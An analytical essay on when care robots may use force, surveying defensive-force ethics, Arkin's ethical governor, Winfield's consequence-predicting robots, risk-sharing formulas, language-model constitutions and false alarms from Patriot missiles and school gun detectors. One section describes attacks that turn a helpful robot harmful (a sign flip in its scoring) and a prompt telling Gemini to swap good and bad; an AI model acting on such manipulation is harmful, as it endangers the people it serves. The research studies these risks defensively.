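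Sparrow agrees that keeping a human in the loop would solve the problem for a while, since the person who approves the force is responsible for it. But he expects armies to abandon this practice as combat becomes too fast for people and as enemies attack the communication links. He also points out that a pilot may depend on a computer to label aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. An employee who sees the word "attacker" on her screen and has one second to approve a robot's shove is in much the same position.

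### Robots without fear or favour

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues for military robots partly because they have no life to protect. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway because waiting could kill him. A robot can wait until it is sure, and if waiting is a mistake, the army loses a machine. As *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* explains, Arkin only wants robots to do better than the average human soldier, not to be morally perfect. His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a US Army medical survey during the Iraq War, in which troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and said that they didn't know what counted as one. The survey gives good reason to doubt soldiers but can't show that a robot would do better.

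In *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, MacIntosh (2014) supports autonomous weapons but doubts part of Arkin's argument. Military robots are expensive, and losing one may lead to deaths later, so there could be good reason for a robot to defend itself. This matters less for a care robot, which is much cheaper to replace than a warplane.

A bigger problem is that Arkin's argument concerns a robot that is itself under attack. In the flat, the woman is in danger, not the robot. If the robot waits another five seconds to be sure, it is less likely to harm the man by mistake, but the woman is exposed to the knife for those five seconds. Its lack of fear doesn't remove the choice between acting too early and acting too late. It still helps, because the robot won't panic and hit harder than necessary, and it can put its own arm in front of the blade.

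MacIntosh also notes that a robot can't plead self-defence, because it has no interests of its own to defend. He thinks this hardly matters, since people may use force to protect others and may therefore use robots to do it. Eggert thinks that rules for autonomous weapons should be considerably more restrictive than rules for soldiers, because soldiers who kill innocent people under pressure or with poor information often have at least a partial excuse, while machines can't be excused.

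An excuse is not a permission, so Eggert's point doesn't show that soldiers may do more than machines. It is more convincing as a claim about what people may write into a machine's rules. An army can forgive a soldier who panics without writing rules that allow panic, but people choose any tolerance for error in a robot in advance. A robot can also have poor information, and then the people who deployed it have to justify letting it act on so little.

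Eggert gives another reason why the rules might differ. People are usually allowed to favour their own lives over those of strangers, but a government must treat its citizens' lives as equally valuable. If it regulates driverless cars, it may have to forbid them to favour their passengers, even though a driver could have favoured herself. She also thinks that cars and weapons need different principles, because a car in an unavoidable crash should reduce harm overall, while a weapon should attack only people who are liable to be attacked. A care robot needs something like the rule for weapons when it faces the man with the knife, and something closer to the rule for cars when it carries the woman past other people on a smoky staircase.

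MacIntosh makes a more ambitious argument for machines. The rule of law is meant to make people live by impartial principles, but the police and judges who apply it are biased, tired and weak-willed. People could build robots to be "unbiased engines of legal purpose". Each robot would not need to master all of morality, because societies already divide moral work. Legislators make laws, judges decide guilt, and officers carry out decisions made above them. A robot could take over one part of this work while people keep the rest.

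He adds that people may see more clearly when they make a plan than in the confusion of carrying it out, so the last moment before using force is not always the best time to reconsider, and that an enemy might hack a weapon that its owner can recall by radio. But he accepts that new facts can make reconsideration necessary. He thinks the main fault of landmines is that armies leave them active after a war ends, even though anyone could have predicted the need to switch them off.

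Seumas Miller questions the comparison with officials. A police officer has institutional rights and duties, which often depend on moral ones. If a robot is not a moral agent, it can't hold the office, however well it performs the tasks. An officer could still use a robot as a tool, but the authority to use force would then belong to the officer.

MacIntosh's own account also contains a tension. He suggests that if people can't write their moral knowledge down, a robot could learn it by copying their reflexes, but such a robot could easily copy their partiality as well. He also concedes that on one conception of law, applying a rule requires arguing about its meaning, which is much harder to automate than following it. Near the end he says that an autonomous device should be "released into the wild" only when it can do the right thing for the right reasons, and that this would require a full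 moral agent able to suffer. No care robot meets that condition. His practical case for limited uses can hold without the condition, but including it brings him surprisingly close to Purves and colleagues.

### Building a robot for the best outcome

In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that moral constraints, such as the one against using one person to save others, apply only to moral agents. Robots are not moral agents, they say, so a robot should bring about the best outcome, even if that is the wrong standard for people. On their view, it would be wrong for a person in the footbridge case to push the heavy man in front of the trolley to save five people, but a robot that pushed him would do nothing wrong. They also argue that it is sometimes wrong to create such a robot, and that uncertainty can make it permissible, or even obligatory, to create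 robots that follow other moral views.

Eggert calls the footbridge puzzle the problem of perverting permissibility, because handing a forbidden act to a machine seems to make it allowed. She accepts that part of what is wrong with pushing the man may concern the agent who pushes him, and that this part is missing if a robot does it. But then it is hard to say whether anyone may put the robot on the bridge. There seems to be nothing wrong with putting it there if it may push him, yet it is odd that a person who may not push him herself may arrange for a machine to do it for her.

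Talbot and colleagues usefully separate what a robot should do from what people may build. Whoever builds the robot and chooses its aims is a moral agent, so the constraints still bind that person. Someone who trained a dog to knock people off bridges could not defend herself by saying that dogs have no duties. Suppose the care robot could save the woman only by shoving her elderly neighbour between her and the knife. A company that designed it to do this would have decided to use bystanders as shields, even without knowing which neighbour it would be.

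Eggert suggests basing the robot's rules on the rights of potential victims, such as a rule that it must never kill civilians. Such a rule works whether or not a robot has intentions. It also avoids a practical difficulty with judging a machine by its aims. If an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills civilians nearby, investigators may be unable to tell whether the deaths were a side effect or the result of a malfunction. But the rule will sometimes forbid a robot from doing what a person would be allowed to do, such as turning the trolley.

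### The attacker, the neighbour and the casualty

These arguments don't show that a robot must never use force against the man with the knife. If he is liable to a broken wrist, the robot violates no right by breaking it, and Eggert's puzzle about who wronged him doesn't arise. Even *Robots and respect*, a later paper by Sparrow, accepts that the usual criticisms don't rule out every tightly limited use of autonomous weapons, although he thinks using them against infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. A flat is more like a city street than an empty sea, because harmless people are everywhere and an attack can look like a struggle to prevent one. The case for letting the robot act therefore depends heavily on how often it would pick the wrong person. Because the robot feels no fear, there is reason for it to use less force than a panicking neighbour would.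 Somebody must also agree beforehand to compensate anyone it injures by mistake.

The elderly neighbour on the stairs has a much stronger complaint. She is not liable to any harm and gains nothing from the rescue, and Eggert thinks moral receptiveness matters most in cases like hers. A robot built to produce the best outcome might injure her badly whenever that spared others more harm, and even Talbot and colleagues think it is sometimes wrong to build such a robot. A rule against seriously injuring uninvolved people is easier to defend, even though it would sometimes stop a robot from doing what a human rescuer could justify. The rule could still allow a robot to brush past her and leave a bruise, provided the company pays for any harm.

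The unconscious woman in the fire has the least reason to care that her rescuer can't grasp moral reasons. MacIntosh asks whether someone dying of thirst would refuse water because a programmed drone had delivered it. He uses the example to argue that being harmed by a robot is no special indignity. That doesn't follow, because the thirsty person wants the water and people rarely want to be injured. But the example does fit the rescue. The woman could have agreed in advance that the robot may injure her shoulder if it has no gentler way to get her out, and her consent would answer most of the moral objections. It would not excuse a company that sold her a robot unable to tell a house fire from cooking smoke.

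## How a robot could be made to decide

Anyone who wants a robot to stop a man with a knife, but not to break a neighbour's hip on the way, has to express that distinction in a form a computer can run. Roboticists have tried lists of prohibitions, simulations of what will happen next, calculations of risk and, more recently, plain English rules for a language model.

Suppose a visitor has run into the flat and is standing behind the man. The robot has called for help and can either wait or push the man. If it waits, there is a 70% chance that he kills the woman. If it pushes him, that chance falls to 10%, but there is a 50% chance that he breaks his wrist and a 20% chance that he falls against the visitor and breaks her arm. These figures are illustrative, and a real robot would struggle to estimate them, but they show how the designs differ even when the robot's information is correct.

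### A governor that blocks forbidden force

The best-known design that relies on prohibitions comes from military robotics. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. The name comes from the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

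The governor first turns sensor data and mission details into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then checks these against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any of them applies. If none applies, it looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and blocks the attack if it finds none. The robot therefore never uses lethal force that is allowed but not required. Finally, the governor searches for the combination of weapon and release position that does the least harm to anyone other than the target. If that harm is still too great given the target's importance, it blocks the attack.

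Arkin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated drone. When the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery. When it found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi, the governor selected a bomb position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The design is known for its prohibitions, but it also calculates which option is the lesser evil. The limits it used for acceptable damage were hypothetical.

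This governor covers only lethal force, so a care company would need its own rules. Suppose those rules require the robot to stop attacks on the woman and forbid it to injure anyone who isn't attacking. The software then needs a yes or no answer to whether the push will injure the visitor, but the push has a one in five chance of doing so. If any chance of injury counts as a yes, the governor blocks the push, along with most of the robot's everyday movements near people.

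The usual remedy is a threshold. The governor would block the push with a limit of 10% and allow it with a limit of 25%. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) that nobody agrees on where to set such a limit. They also warn that raising the limit when more is at stake could turn the rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism, which people who favour absolute rules wanted to avoid.

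*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), a companion report, adds a human override. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must each send a code before the robot may make an attack that the governor forbids. The system lists every rule the attack would break for the operator to tick off, and reports the override to higher authorities. But one operator can block an attack immediately and without explanation, which Arkin and colleagues call a form of emergency stop. They suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits forbidden attacks, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

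That is a sensible default for an armed drone, because holding fire usually spares lives. It is much less safe in the flat, where nobody could collect two codes in time and a blocked push leaves the woman with a 70% chance of dying.

Another weakness of the override is that, in the report's logic table, it reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator uses it to stop an attack, and a moment later the governor withdraws permission to fire because the target has moved next to a hospital. If the override is still on, it turns "do not fire" into "fire". The two-person check ought to catch this, but a stop control that can only block force would avoid the problem.

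Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) wrote that Arkin's work was based on simulation, and that they knew of only two projects that had given real robots even limited moral principles. Arkin later told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening Ethical Governor" for health care.

### Predicting who will come to harm

One of those two projects, described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), was an experiment with small wheeled robots. One robot had a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Every half second, the software simulated up to about 30 possible movements, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated how dangerous each would be for the robot and anyone else nearby.

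The robot chooses the movement that is least dangerous for the person. If every movement leaves the person equally safe, it does whatever is safe for itself. In the paper's example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and danger is rated from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still, turns left or carries straight on, the person falls in, and the danger to them is 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed, and the danger to each is 4, so it turns right. The rule allows a minor collision, which also endangers the robot, to prevent a serious injury to the person.

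A second robot stood in for the person in the tests. It could not detect the hole, which was just a marked-off square in the software, and drove straight towards it. The rescuer cut across the second robot's path and set off its collision avoidance, which turned it away. This worked in every run, although the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

The team then sent two robots towards the hole at once and ran the test 33 times. Winfield (2014) gives the results in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The rescuer saved one robot in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it saved neither, even though it had time to save at least one. The videos showed it setting off towards one robot, turning towards the other almost immediately, and reaching neither.

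The software caused this dithering because it chose afresh every half second and kept no record of its last choice. The two robots were in almost equal danger, so the rescuer could turn away from the one it had started towards. The rescuer succeeded mostly when small differences in starting position or timing happened to put one robot in danger first.

Winfield and colleagues left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is reasonable if there might be a moral reason to save one person before another, but the robot could have stopped wavering without a moral theory, by choosing at random which robot to save and sticking with that choice. A care robot would need a similar rule. If it reconsidered every half second, it might begin to push the man, stop when the visitor moved, and begin again, which could startle him without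 getting the knife away from the woman.

The experiment is less informative about the rest of the scene. An overhead tracking system gave the rescuer the position of everything, and the rescuer's software assumed that the other robot would keep moving in a straight line, which a man in a struggle won't do. The rule for choosing an action also considers only one person in danger. If that person is the woman, then under the rule the robot should push the man, even if this harms the visitor. If the robot has to consider everyone, somebody must decide how to compare the woman's danger with the visitor's, and whether an injury to the attacker's wrist matters as much as the same injury to one of them.

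### Adding up the risks

Engineers who work on driverless cars have gone further with that comparison. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present software that generates many possible paths for a car and estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the resulting harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. H rises with the sudden change in speed that a crash would cause, following an S-shaped curve, so a pedestrian would be harmed much more than the driver of a heavy car. The same formula works for the flat if H is 1 for death and 0.2 for a broken bone.

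| Person | Risk if the robot waits | Risk if it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Man | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Visitor | 0 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Geisslinger and colleagues combined five principles for sharing risk and analysed their effects in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The principle of keeping total risk low favours the push. So does the principle of treating people equally, because waiting places all the risk on the woman. A third principle, giving priority to the worst-off person, also favours the push.

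The fourth principle accounts for responsibility, so the planner can give less weight to a person who created the danger. This is the closest any of these designs comes to considering liability. If the man's injuries counted for nothing, the total for pushing would fall to 0.14. The fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. If that maximum were 0.05 per person, both options would exceed it, and the robot would need another rule to choose between them.

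Now suppose the one-in-five chance is that the man knocks the visitor down the stairs and kills her. Her risk rises from 0.04 to 0.20 and the total for pushing rises to 0.40, still well below 0.70, so the robot pushes. But the visitor threatens nobody, and many people who would accept a small chance of breaking her arm would not accept a 20% chance of killing her to save one other person. The total counts a risk to her the same as a risk to the woman, so it leaves out the difference between harming someone and failing to protect someone.

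A designer could correct for this by giving extra weight to harm the robot causes to uninvolved people. If the visitor's risk counts three times, the robot still pushes when her arm is in danger but waits when her life is in danger. If her risk counts twice, the robot pushes in both cases. Engineers can easily add such a weight, but they have no formula for choosing between two and three.

### Protecting the worst-off person

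In *Ethics for Robots*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2019) builds on John Rawls's idea that fair rules are those that people would choose if they didn't know which position they would occupy. Leben argues that they would want the worst position to be as good as possible. So instead of adding up the risks, a robot should work out how the worst-off person would fare under each action, and pick the action for which that outcome is least bad. If two actions tie, it should compare the next-worst-off people.

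His example is a police robot that comes across a violent crime. If the robot does nothing, the victim loses 70 points and the criminal none. If it restrains the criminal, the criminal loses 10 and the victim none. If it kills the criminal, he loses 99. The robot compares the worst result of each action, −70, −10 and −99, and restrains the criminal because −10 is the smallest loss.

This rule permits much less force than most accounts of self-defence. If the robot couldn't restrain the criminal, it would have to do nothing, because −70 is better than −99. Thomson, by contrast, thinks a defender may kill to save her eyes or legs. If the robot could stop the criminal from killing the victim only by killing him, the worst result would be −99 either way. Leben has his rescue robots choose at random when two people stand to lose the same amount, so by the same reasoning this robot would toss a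 coin between a victim and her would-be murderer. That seems wrong, and it happens because the rule compares losses regardless of who caused the danger.

The rule also protects the visitor less than it might seem to. In Leben's rescue examples, the points stand for a percentage loss in the chance of survival, so a 20% chance of death is −20. If the visitor faced that risk, the robot would push the man. It would do so at any risk to the visitor below 70%, the woman's chance of death if it waited. Under the simple total, the limit would be 50%. If five visitors each faced a 20% risk, the robot would still push the man under Leben's rule, but would wait under the simple total.

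In a fire, the rule could make a care robot leave its owner behind. Leben measures each person's loss from their previous state of health, so a healthy person who dies loses more than a frail one. He accepts that a robot should let many sick people die to save one younger, healthier person if everyone it leaves behind is almost certain to die. In a fire that deadly, the robot would rescue a healthy visitor instead of the frail woman it was bought to look after. In less extreme emergencies, the rule usually favours her, because a healthy person can survive longer without help.

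Leben also proposes that a robot act only when someone calls for help, a condition that doesn't depend on comparing losses. In a thought experiment he calls intentionally provocative, police robots stand in every room and street but stay inactive until someone shouts a phrase such as "9-1-1 Help!" A robot then announces what it is doing, tells everybody to freeze and asks each person whether they need assistance. Boxers never call for help, so they don't activate the robots, and play-fighting children can explain that it was a game.

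This would prevent many unwanted interventions and give people in the room some control over when a robot may use force. However, a woman with a hand over her mouth can't shout. The visitor could shout for her, but the attacker could also call for help, so a call doesn't show who needs protecting. Asking everybody to freeze also takes time that the woman may not have. A call for help is therefore a good condition for activating the robot, but a poor reason for it to hurt anyone. Leben takes no position on whether autonomous police robots will be workable soon.

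### Looking back from each outcome

None of the methods so far handles the one-in-five chance well. Kolker and colleagues tested a different approach, hypothetical retrospection, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had proposed. The decision-maker imagines each possible outcome of an action and asks, looking back from that outcome, whether the choice was defensible given what anyone could have known at the time.

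Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing, but can still defend the choice, because an even chance of a holiday was worth far more than an apple. Anyone who takes the apple has to admit that they passed up that chance. The coin toss is therefore the better choice, even though it can lead to the worst result. If every action has some possible outcome in which it can't be defended, the decision-maker chooses the action that is most acceptable in its most likely outcomes.

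If the robot in the flat waits, the outcome hardest to defend is the woman's death, which it could have prevented by taking a one-in-five chance of breaking the visitor's arm. If it pushes the visitor and breaks her arm, the company can tell her that the woman would probably have died otherwise and that the risk to the visitor was small. The visitor may still be angry, and the company may owe her money, but it has a reason to give her. That reason is far weaker if the push kills her, because she would have lost her life to a danger she had no part in creating.

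The method has an advantage over a single total because someone must be able to justify the choice to each person it could harm. It also doesn't need an exact exchange rate between very different goods. In Kolker and colleagues' software, a designer can put some outcomes in a higher class, so that no number of apples outweighs a holiday, and can forbid some states outright.

But the designers must choose the moral theory that the software checks actions against, and a strict ban on harming bystanders could reverse its answer. The software must also be given the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The researchers applied the method to an automated library, where there is more time to list the possibilities than in a knife attack.

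### Rules for a language model

Designers can also give a language model a list of rules in ordinary English, as in AutoRT. Researchers call this list a constitution. The model takes the list, a description of the scene and a proposed action, and judges whether the action breaks any of the rules.

*SciFi-Benchmark* tested how well such judgements match human ones. The researchers used a language model to recall decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to invent better and worse alternatives. Three people then labelled 264 possible answers to 51 questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 79.4% of the time with no constitution and 95.8% with the best one. The decisions made in the stories matched only 21.2% of the time.

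The gain from 79.4% to 95.8% probably overstates what a constitution does. The model had to decide whether an answer was desirable when it had no constitution, but whether the answer broke the rules when it had one, and the researchers acknowledge that the second question is usually easier. The scores also cover only the 189 answers on which all three people agreed, so they leave out the cases where a robot would most need guidance. And the model only judged written answers, without controlling a robot or facing a deadline.

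The constitution that scored 95.8% was a version of Asimov's Three Laws that a language model had amended. Its score fell to 45.0% when the researchers told the model to swap its understanding of good and bad. A generated constitution with 128 rules scored highest under that instruction, at 92.3%. However, it was more than 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, and the researchers note that people would struggle to check it and that it would slow the model down. The delay would be a problem for a robot that has two seconds to respond to a knife.

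The model had produced a rule, from a play about a robot uprising, against starting violence except in immediate self-defence. The amending process treated the exception as a loophole and changed the rule to forbid self-defence that carries any risk of harm to a human. That is sensible for a robot protecting itself, but if a company applied the same wording to the protection of others, the robot in the flat could never push the man, even with no visitor in the room. The researchers insist that people must review such rules before anyone uses them. This example shows that an automatic edit could otherwise settle a moral question that philosophers still dispute.

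Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark is closer to a robot's ordinary work because it draws mostly on images from real robots and hospital reports of injuries. Sermanet and colleagues reported a top score of 84.3% on it with generated constitutions. Google DeepMind released an upgraded version that added video in September 2025. These tests help show whether a model can identify a knife near a child as dangerous. A choice between the woman and the visitor is much harder to score because people disagree about the right answer.

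A constitution still leaves open the choices that the older designs made visible. If it tells the robot to prevent serious harm and not to injure bystanders, the model still has to decide how much weight to give a one-in-five chance of harm. An engineer can look up that weight in the car planner and change it, but in a language model it may be hard to find and may change with how the scene is worded. The two approaches could work together, with the model interpreting the scene and a simpler program enforcing fixed limits on what the arms may do.

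### Turning a helpful robot against people

These designs all need a robot that can predict what will hurt people, and someone could use that ability to hurt people. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how easily this could happen, using two humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. One played a human who had to choose between two buttons, and the other was an assistant that knew which button was correct.

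The assistant's software predicted the result of five actions: going to either button, pointing to either button, or doing nothing. It then scored each result. The researchers made three versions of the assistant, which differed from one another by a single line of code. In the helpful version, the score was the human's benefit, so the assistant pointed to the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. When the researchers replaced this with the assistant's own benefit, it went to the correct button itself and ignored the human. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's benefit, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the human was about to choose correctly.

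The experiment was simple, and the software assumed that the human would always follow the assistant's advice. But the same change would be far more dangerous in a care robot that is allowed to use force. Putting a minus sign in front of the value for the woman's safety could make the robot hold her still for her attacker. The instruction that made Gemini swap good and bad is a similar attack on a language model. When Gemini had no constitution, the instruction cut its agreement with people from 79.4% to 23.3%.

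Vanderelst and Winfield still support work on ethical robots. They consider making each robot check its rules against a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that engineering can't solve the problem without regulation. Engineers can still limit the damage by fitting motors too weak to do serious harm, since changing the software can't make them stronger. But a robot with weak arms might not be able to push the man away from the woman.

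## Misreading the situation

In the worked example, the robot had correct information that the man was attacking the woman. A real robot would have to infer this from its cameras and microphones, and would sometimes be wrong. It might mistake a harmless scene for an attack (a false alarm) or fail to recognize an attack (a miss). Designers can reduce false alarms by making the robot wait for stronger evidence, but it will then miss more attacks or respond too late.

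### How sure the robot should be

Suppose the robot can either use force on the man or do nothing. A simple calculation of whether force is worth using needs six quantities:

- p is the probability that he is an attacker.
- s is the chance that force would stop him.
- L is the harm that force averts if it works.
- H is the harm that force does to him.
- w is the weight given to harming a real attacker.
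- k is the weight given to harming an innocent person.

If he is an attacker, force averts sL of harm on average and costs wH. If he is innocent, it costs kH and averts nothing. Force therefore does more good than harm when

p(sL − wH) > (1 − p)kH

which rearranges to

p > kH / (sL − wH + kH)

This holds only if sL is greater than wH. Otherwise force has no net benefit even when the person is certainly an attacker, so no amount of evidence can justify it.

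The figures below are an illustration and don't come from any real robot. L is 1, meaning a death, and w is 0.2.

| Case | s | H | k | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force as harmful as the attack | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 0.89 |
| The same force, with less weight on innocent people | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Force that breaks a wrist | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.57 |
| Very harmful force that usually fails | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 0.98 |

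If the robot used force every time it was exactly at the threshold of 0.89, about 11 in every 100 people it hurt would be innocent. The threshold is much lower if the robot uses gentler force. A robot too weak to stop most attackers has to be almost certain before it uses force.

Engineers can measure s, at least roughly, but w and k are moral judgements. The dispute between Thomson and McMahan about blameless attackers is partly about w. If a delusional man still has his right not to be killed, w might be 1. In the first row, wH would then exceed sL, so the robot could not use lethal force no matter how sure it was. That result is close to McMahan's view.

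The formula leaves out gentler options, so a robot could pass the test and still break the rule that force must be necessary. It also ignores bystanders. It treats the choice as final, although a robot can often wait a second and look again, which makes p more accurate but may reduce the harm it can still avert. And it assumes that if the man is innocent, nobody needs help. If he is taking the knife away from a woman who is trying to harm herself, hurting him also stops him from helping her, and kH understates the harm.

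Like the risk totals for driverless cars, the formula lets enough benefit to one person outweigh harm to another. Someone who thinks innocent people have a right not to be hurt could still use the threshold as a minimum, because force that fails the test is hard to defend on any view. Force may still be wrong even if it passes.

### When attacks are rare

A robot can have an excellent detector and still fall far below these thresholds, because nearly everything it sees is harmless. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is a real attack, and the detector recognises 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless scenes. In 100,000 scenes, it will probably catch the one attack but also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct.

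The robot could use a second check, just as good as the first and fully independent of it, and act only if both signal an attack. The second check removes 99.9% of the false alarms, leaving about 0.1 for every 100,000 scenes, and keeps 99% of the correct alarms. A double alarm is right about 91% of the time, just above the strictest threshold for force that usually works. However, the robot now misses about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

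Real checks are rarely independent. If glare causes one program to mistake a phone for a blade, a second program that receives the same image may make the same mistake, and so may a person viewing it on a screen. If the second check repeated just 10% of the first one's false alarms, both would raise a false alarm in about ten of every 100,000 scenes, and a double alarm would be right only 9% of the time. Even if the second check repeated only 1% of them, a double alarm would be right about 50% of the time, which is too low for every case in the table.

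Adding a microphone helps with glare, because reflected light doesn't affect it. It doesn't help if the woman and the man are rehearsing a play, because the scene contains both a knife and a scream. Two sensors can fail together because they share a camera or because the same unusual event would fool both.

Another remedy is to make the robot look for attacks only when they are more likely, as in Leben's proposal that police robots stay inactive until somebody calls for help. If one call in 100 involved a real attack, a single alarm from the same detector would be right about 91% of the time. The call would be a second check, provided people didn't call as a joke or to mislead the robot.

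### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system, which was built to shoot down aircraft and missiles, killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq after it misidentified their aircraft as Iraqi missiles. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot.

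A British Ministry of Defence investigation into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria for that label covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery sent an electronic request for identification but received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The investigators thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

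There were several checks here, but none was a good independent test of the software's label. The crew saw only a symbol that was already labelled, so their decision depended on the same radar data as the label. The identification request provided a different kind of evidence, but a missing reply did not reliably indicate an enemy missile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either.

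The crews also faced far more friendly flights than enemy missiles. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the main phase of the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many batteries, even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody eventually.

### Gun detectors in schools

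A larger number of examples now come from American schools, many of which have software that scans live camera footage for guns and alerts staff or police. People with guns may act on these alerts, although the software itself uses no force.

On 20 October 2025, a false alarm from one of these systems brought armed police to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a student, was sitting with friends after football practice when the system, made by Omnilert, sent an alert at 7:04 p.m. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained reviewers had cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal reported it anyway to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officers arrived at 7:23, and the police found only an empty packet of Doritos. Allen told The Baltimore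 Banner that they pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

The packet may not have caused the alert. The state's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held an object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, whereas Omnilert blamed the lighting on the packet. The Baltimore Banner reports the inspector general's explanation of how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, and people who do that on a phone can overlook the next message. Fifteen people had received the alert, but only a few were responsible for deciding how to respond.

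The human check worked within two minutes, and the danger came from a false alarm that kept circulating after people had rejected it. A care robot could fail in the same way if its software withdrew an alarm after the robot had started to move its arms or had called the police. In November 2026 Allen and three other students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that Omnilert's own staff review alerts before they reach a school. If they did so that evening, they accepted an image that other people then rejected.

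Allen's grandfather suspects racial bias, since Allen is Black. The inspector general found none and said the software responds to a moving object, not a person's race. That rules out one explanation, but a program that does not use race could still raise more false alarms for some groups than for others. Checking this would require a count of false alarms by group, which the reporting does not include.

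Other schools have had similar alarms. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched Parkville High School, in the same county, and found no weapon (Hoodline, 2025). A Florida middle school locked down after software from ZeroEyes mistook a clarinet for a gun (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). ZeroEyes analysts are supposed to confirm each alert before they pass it on, but they look at the same footage as the software. In November 2026, a Pennsylvania high school that had agreed to help train a detector called Wi-AI switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns (TechSpot, *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector*, 2026).

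Schools and companies have published very few error rates. The Maryland inspector general found that Omnilert had sent Baltimore County staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Presumably even fewer involved a real gun. Jacobs notes that ZeroEyes has released little about its accuracy or false alarms.

The clearest numbers come from Baltimore City, a separate school district that uses entrance scanners made by Evolv. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, pupils at 27 high schools pass through the scanners 14,000 times each morning. About 30% of those entries, or roughly 4,200 a day, trigger an alert, nearly always because of a laptop, can or drink container. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. School officials think the scanners deter pupils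 from bringing weapons. They may be right, but the scanners would also have found almost nothing if few pupils would have brought weapons anyway, or if the scanners had missed the weapons they did bring.

A false-alarm rate of 30% is tolerable, though annoying, when an alarm only leads someone to look inside a bag. The harm H is tiny, so the threshold is low. The same rate would be disastrous for a robot that grabbed people. Kenwood was dangerous because armed officers responded to an alert that was suitable only for starting a review.

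These systems also miss real guns. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a 16-year-old, wounded another student and then shot himself. The school had Omnilert, but the gun was never in view of the cameras running its detector, the company confirmed to Undark (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). A detection rate measured on visible guns would not reflect such a case. The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, while the reviewers at Kenwood needed one or two minutes to reach the right answer, so a review of that length would have come too late even if the gun had been in view.

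### Why attacks are hard to recognise

The robot in the flat has a harder task than a gun detector, which only has to recognise an object. The robot has to recognise an unjust threat, and some of the facts that make a threat unjust are invisible. Two men who agreed to a fist fight may move exactly like an attacker and his victim. Their fight differs from an attack because both men consented, perhaps an hour before the robot came into the room.

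Play-fighting and theatre are familiar examples of harmless scenes that look violent, and a robot might learn to recognise them by laughter or by blows that stop short. A victim who fights back is harder to identify. If a woman takes the knife from a man who is attacking her, a robot that enters as she holds it over him on the floor could easily defend the attacker. A sharper camera image wouldn't help, because the robot would need information about the previous minute, and perhaps the previous year. People who suffer domestic violence may have good reason to act before an outsider can see any danger.

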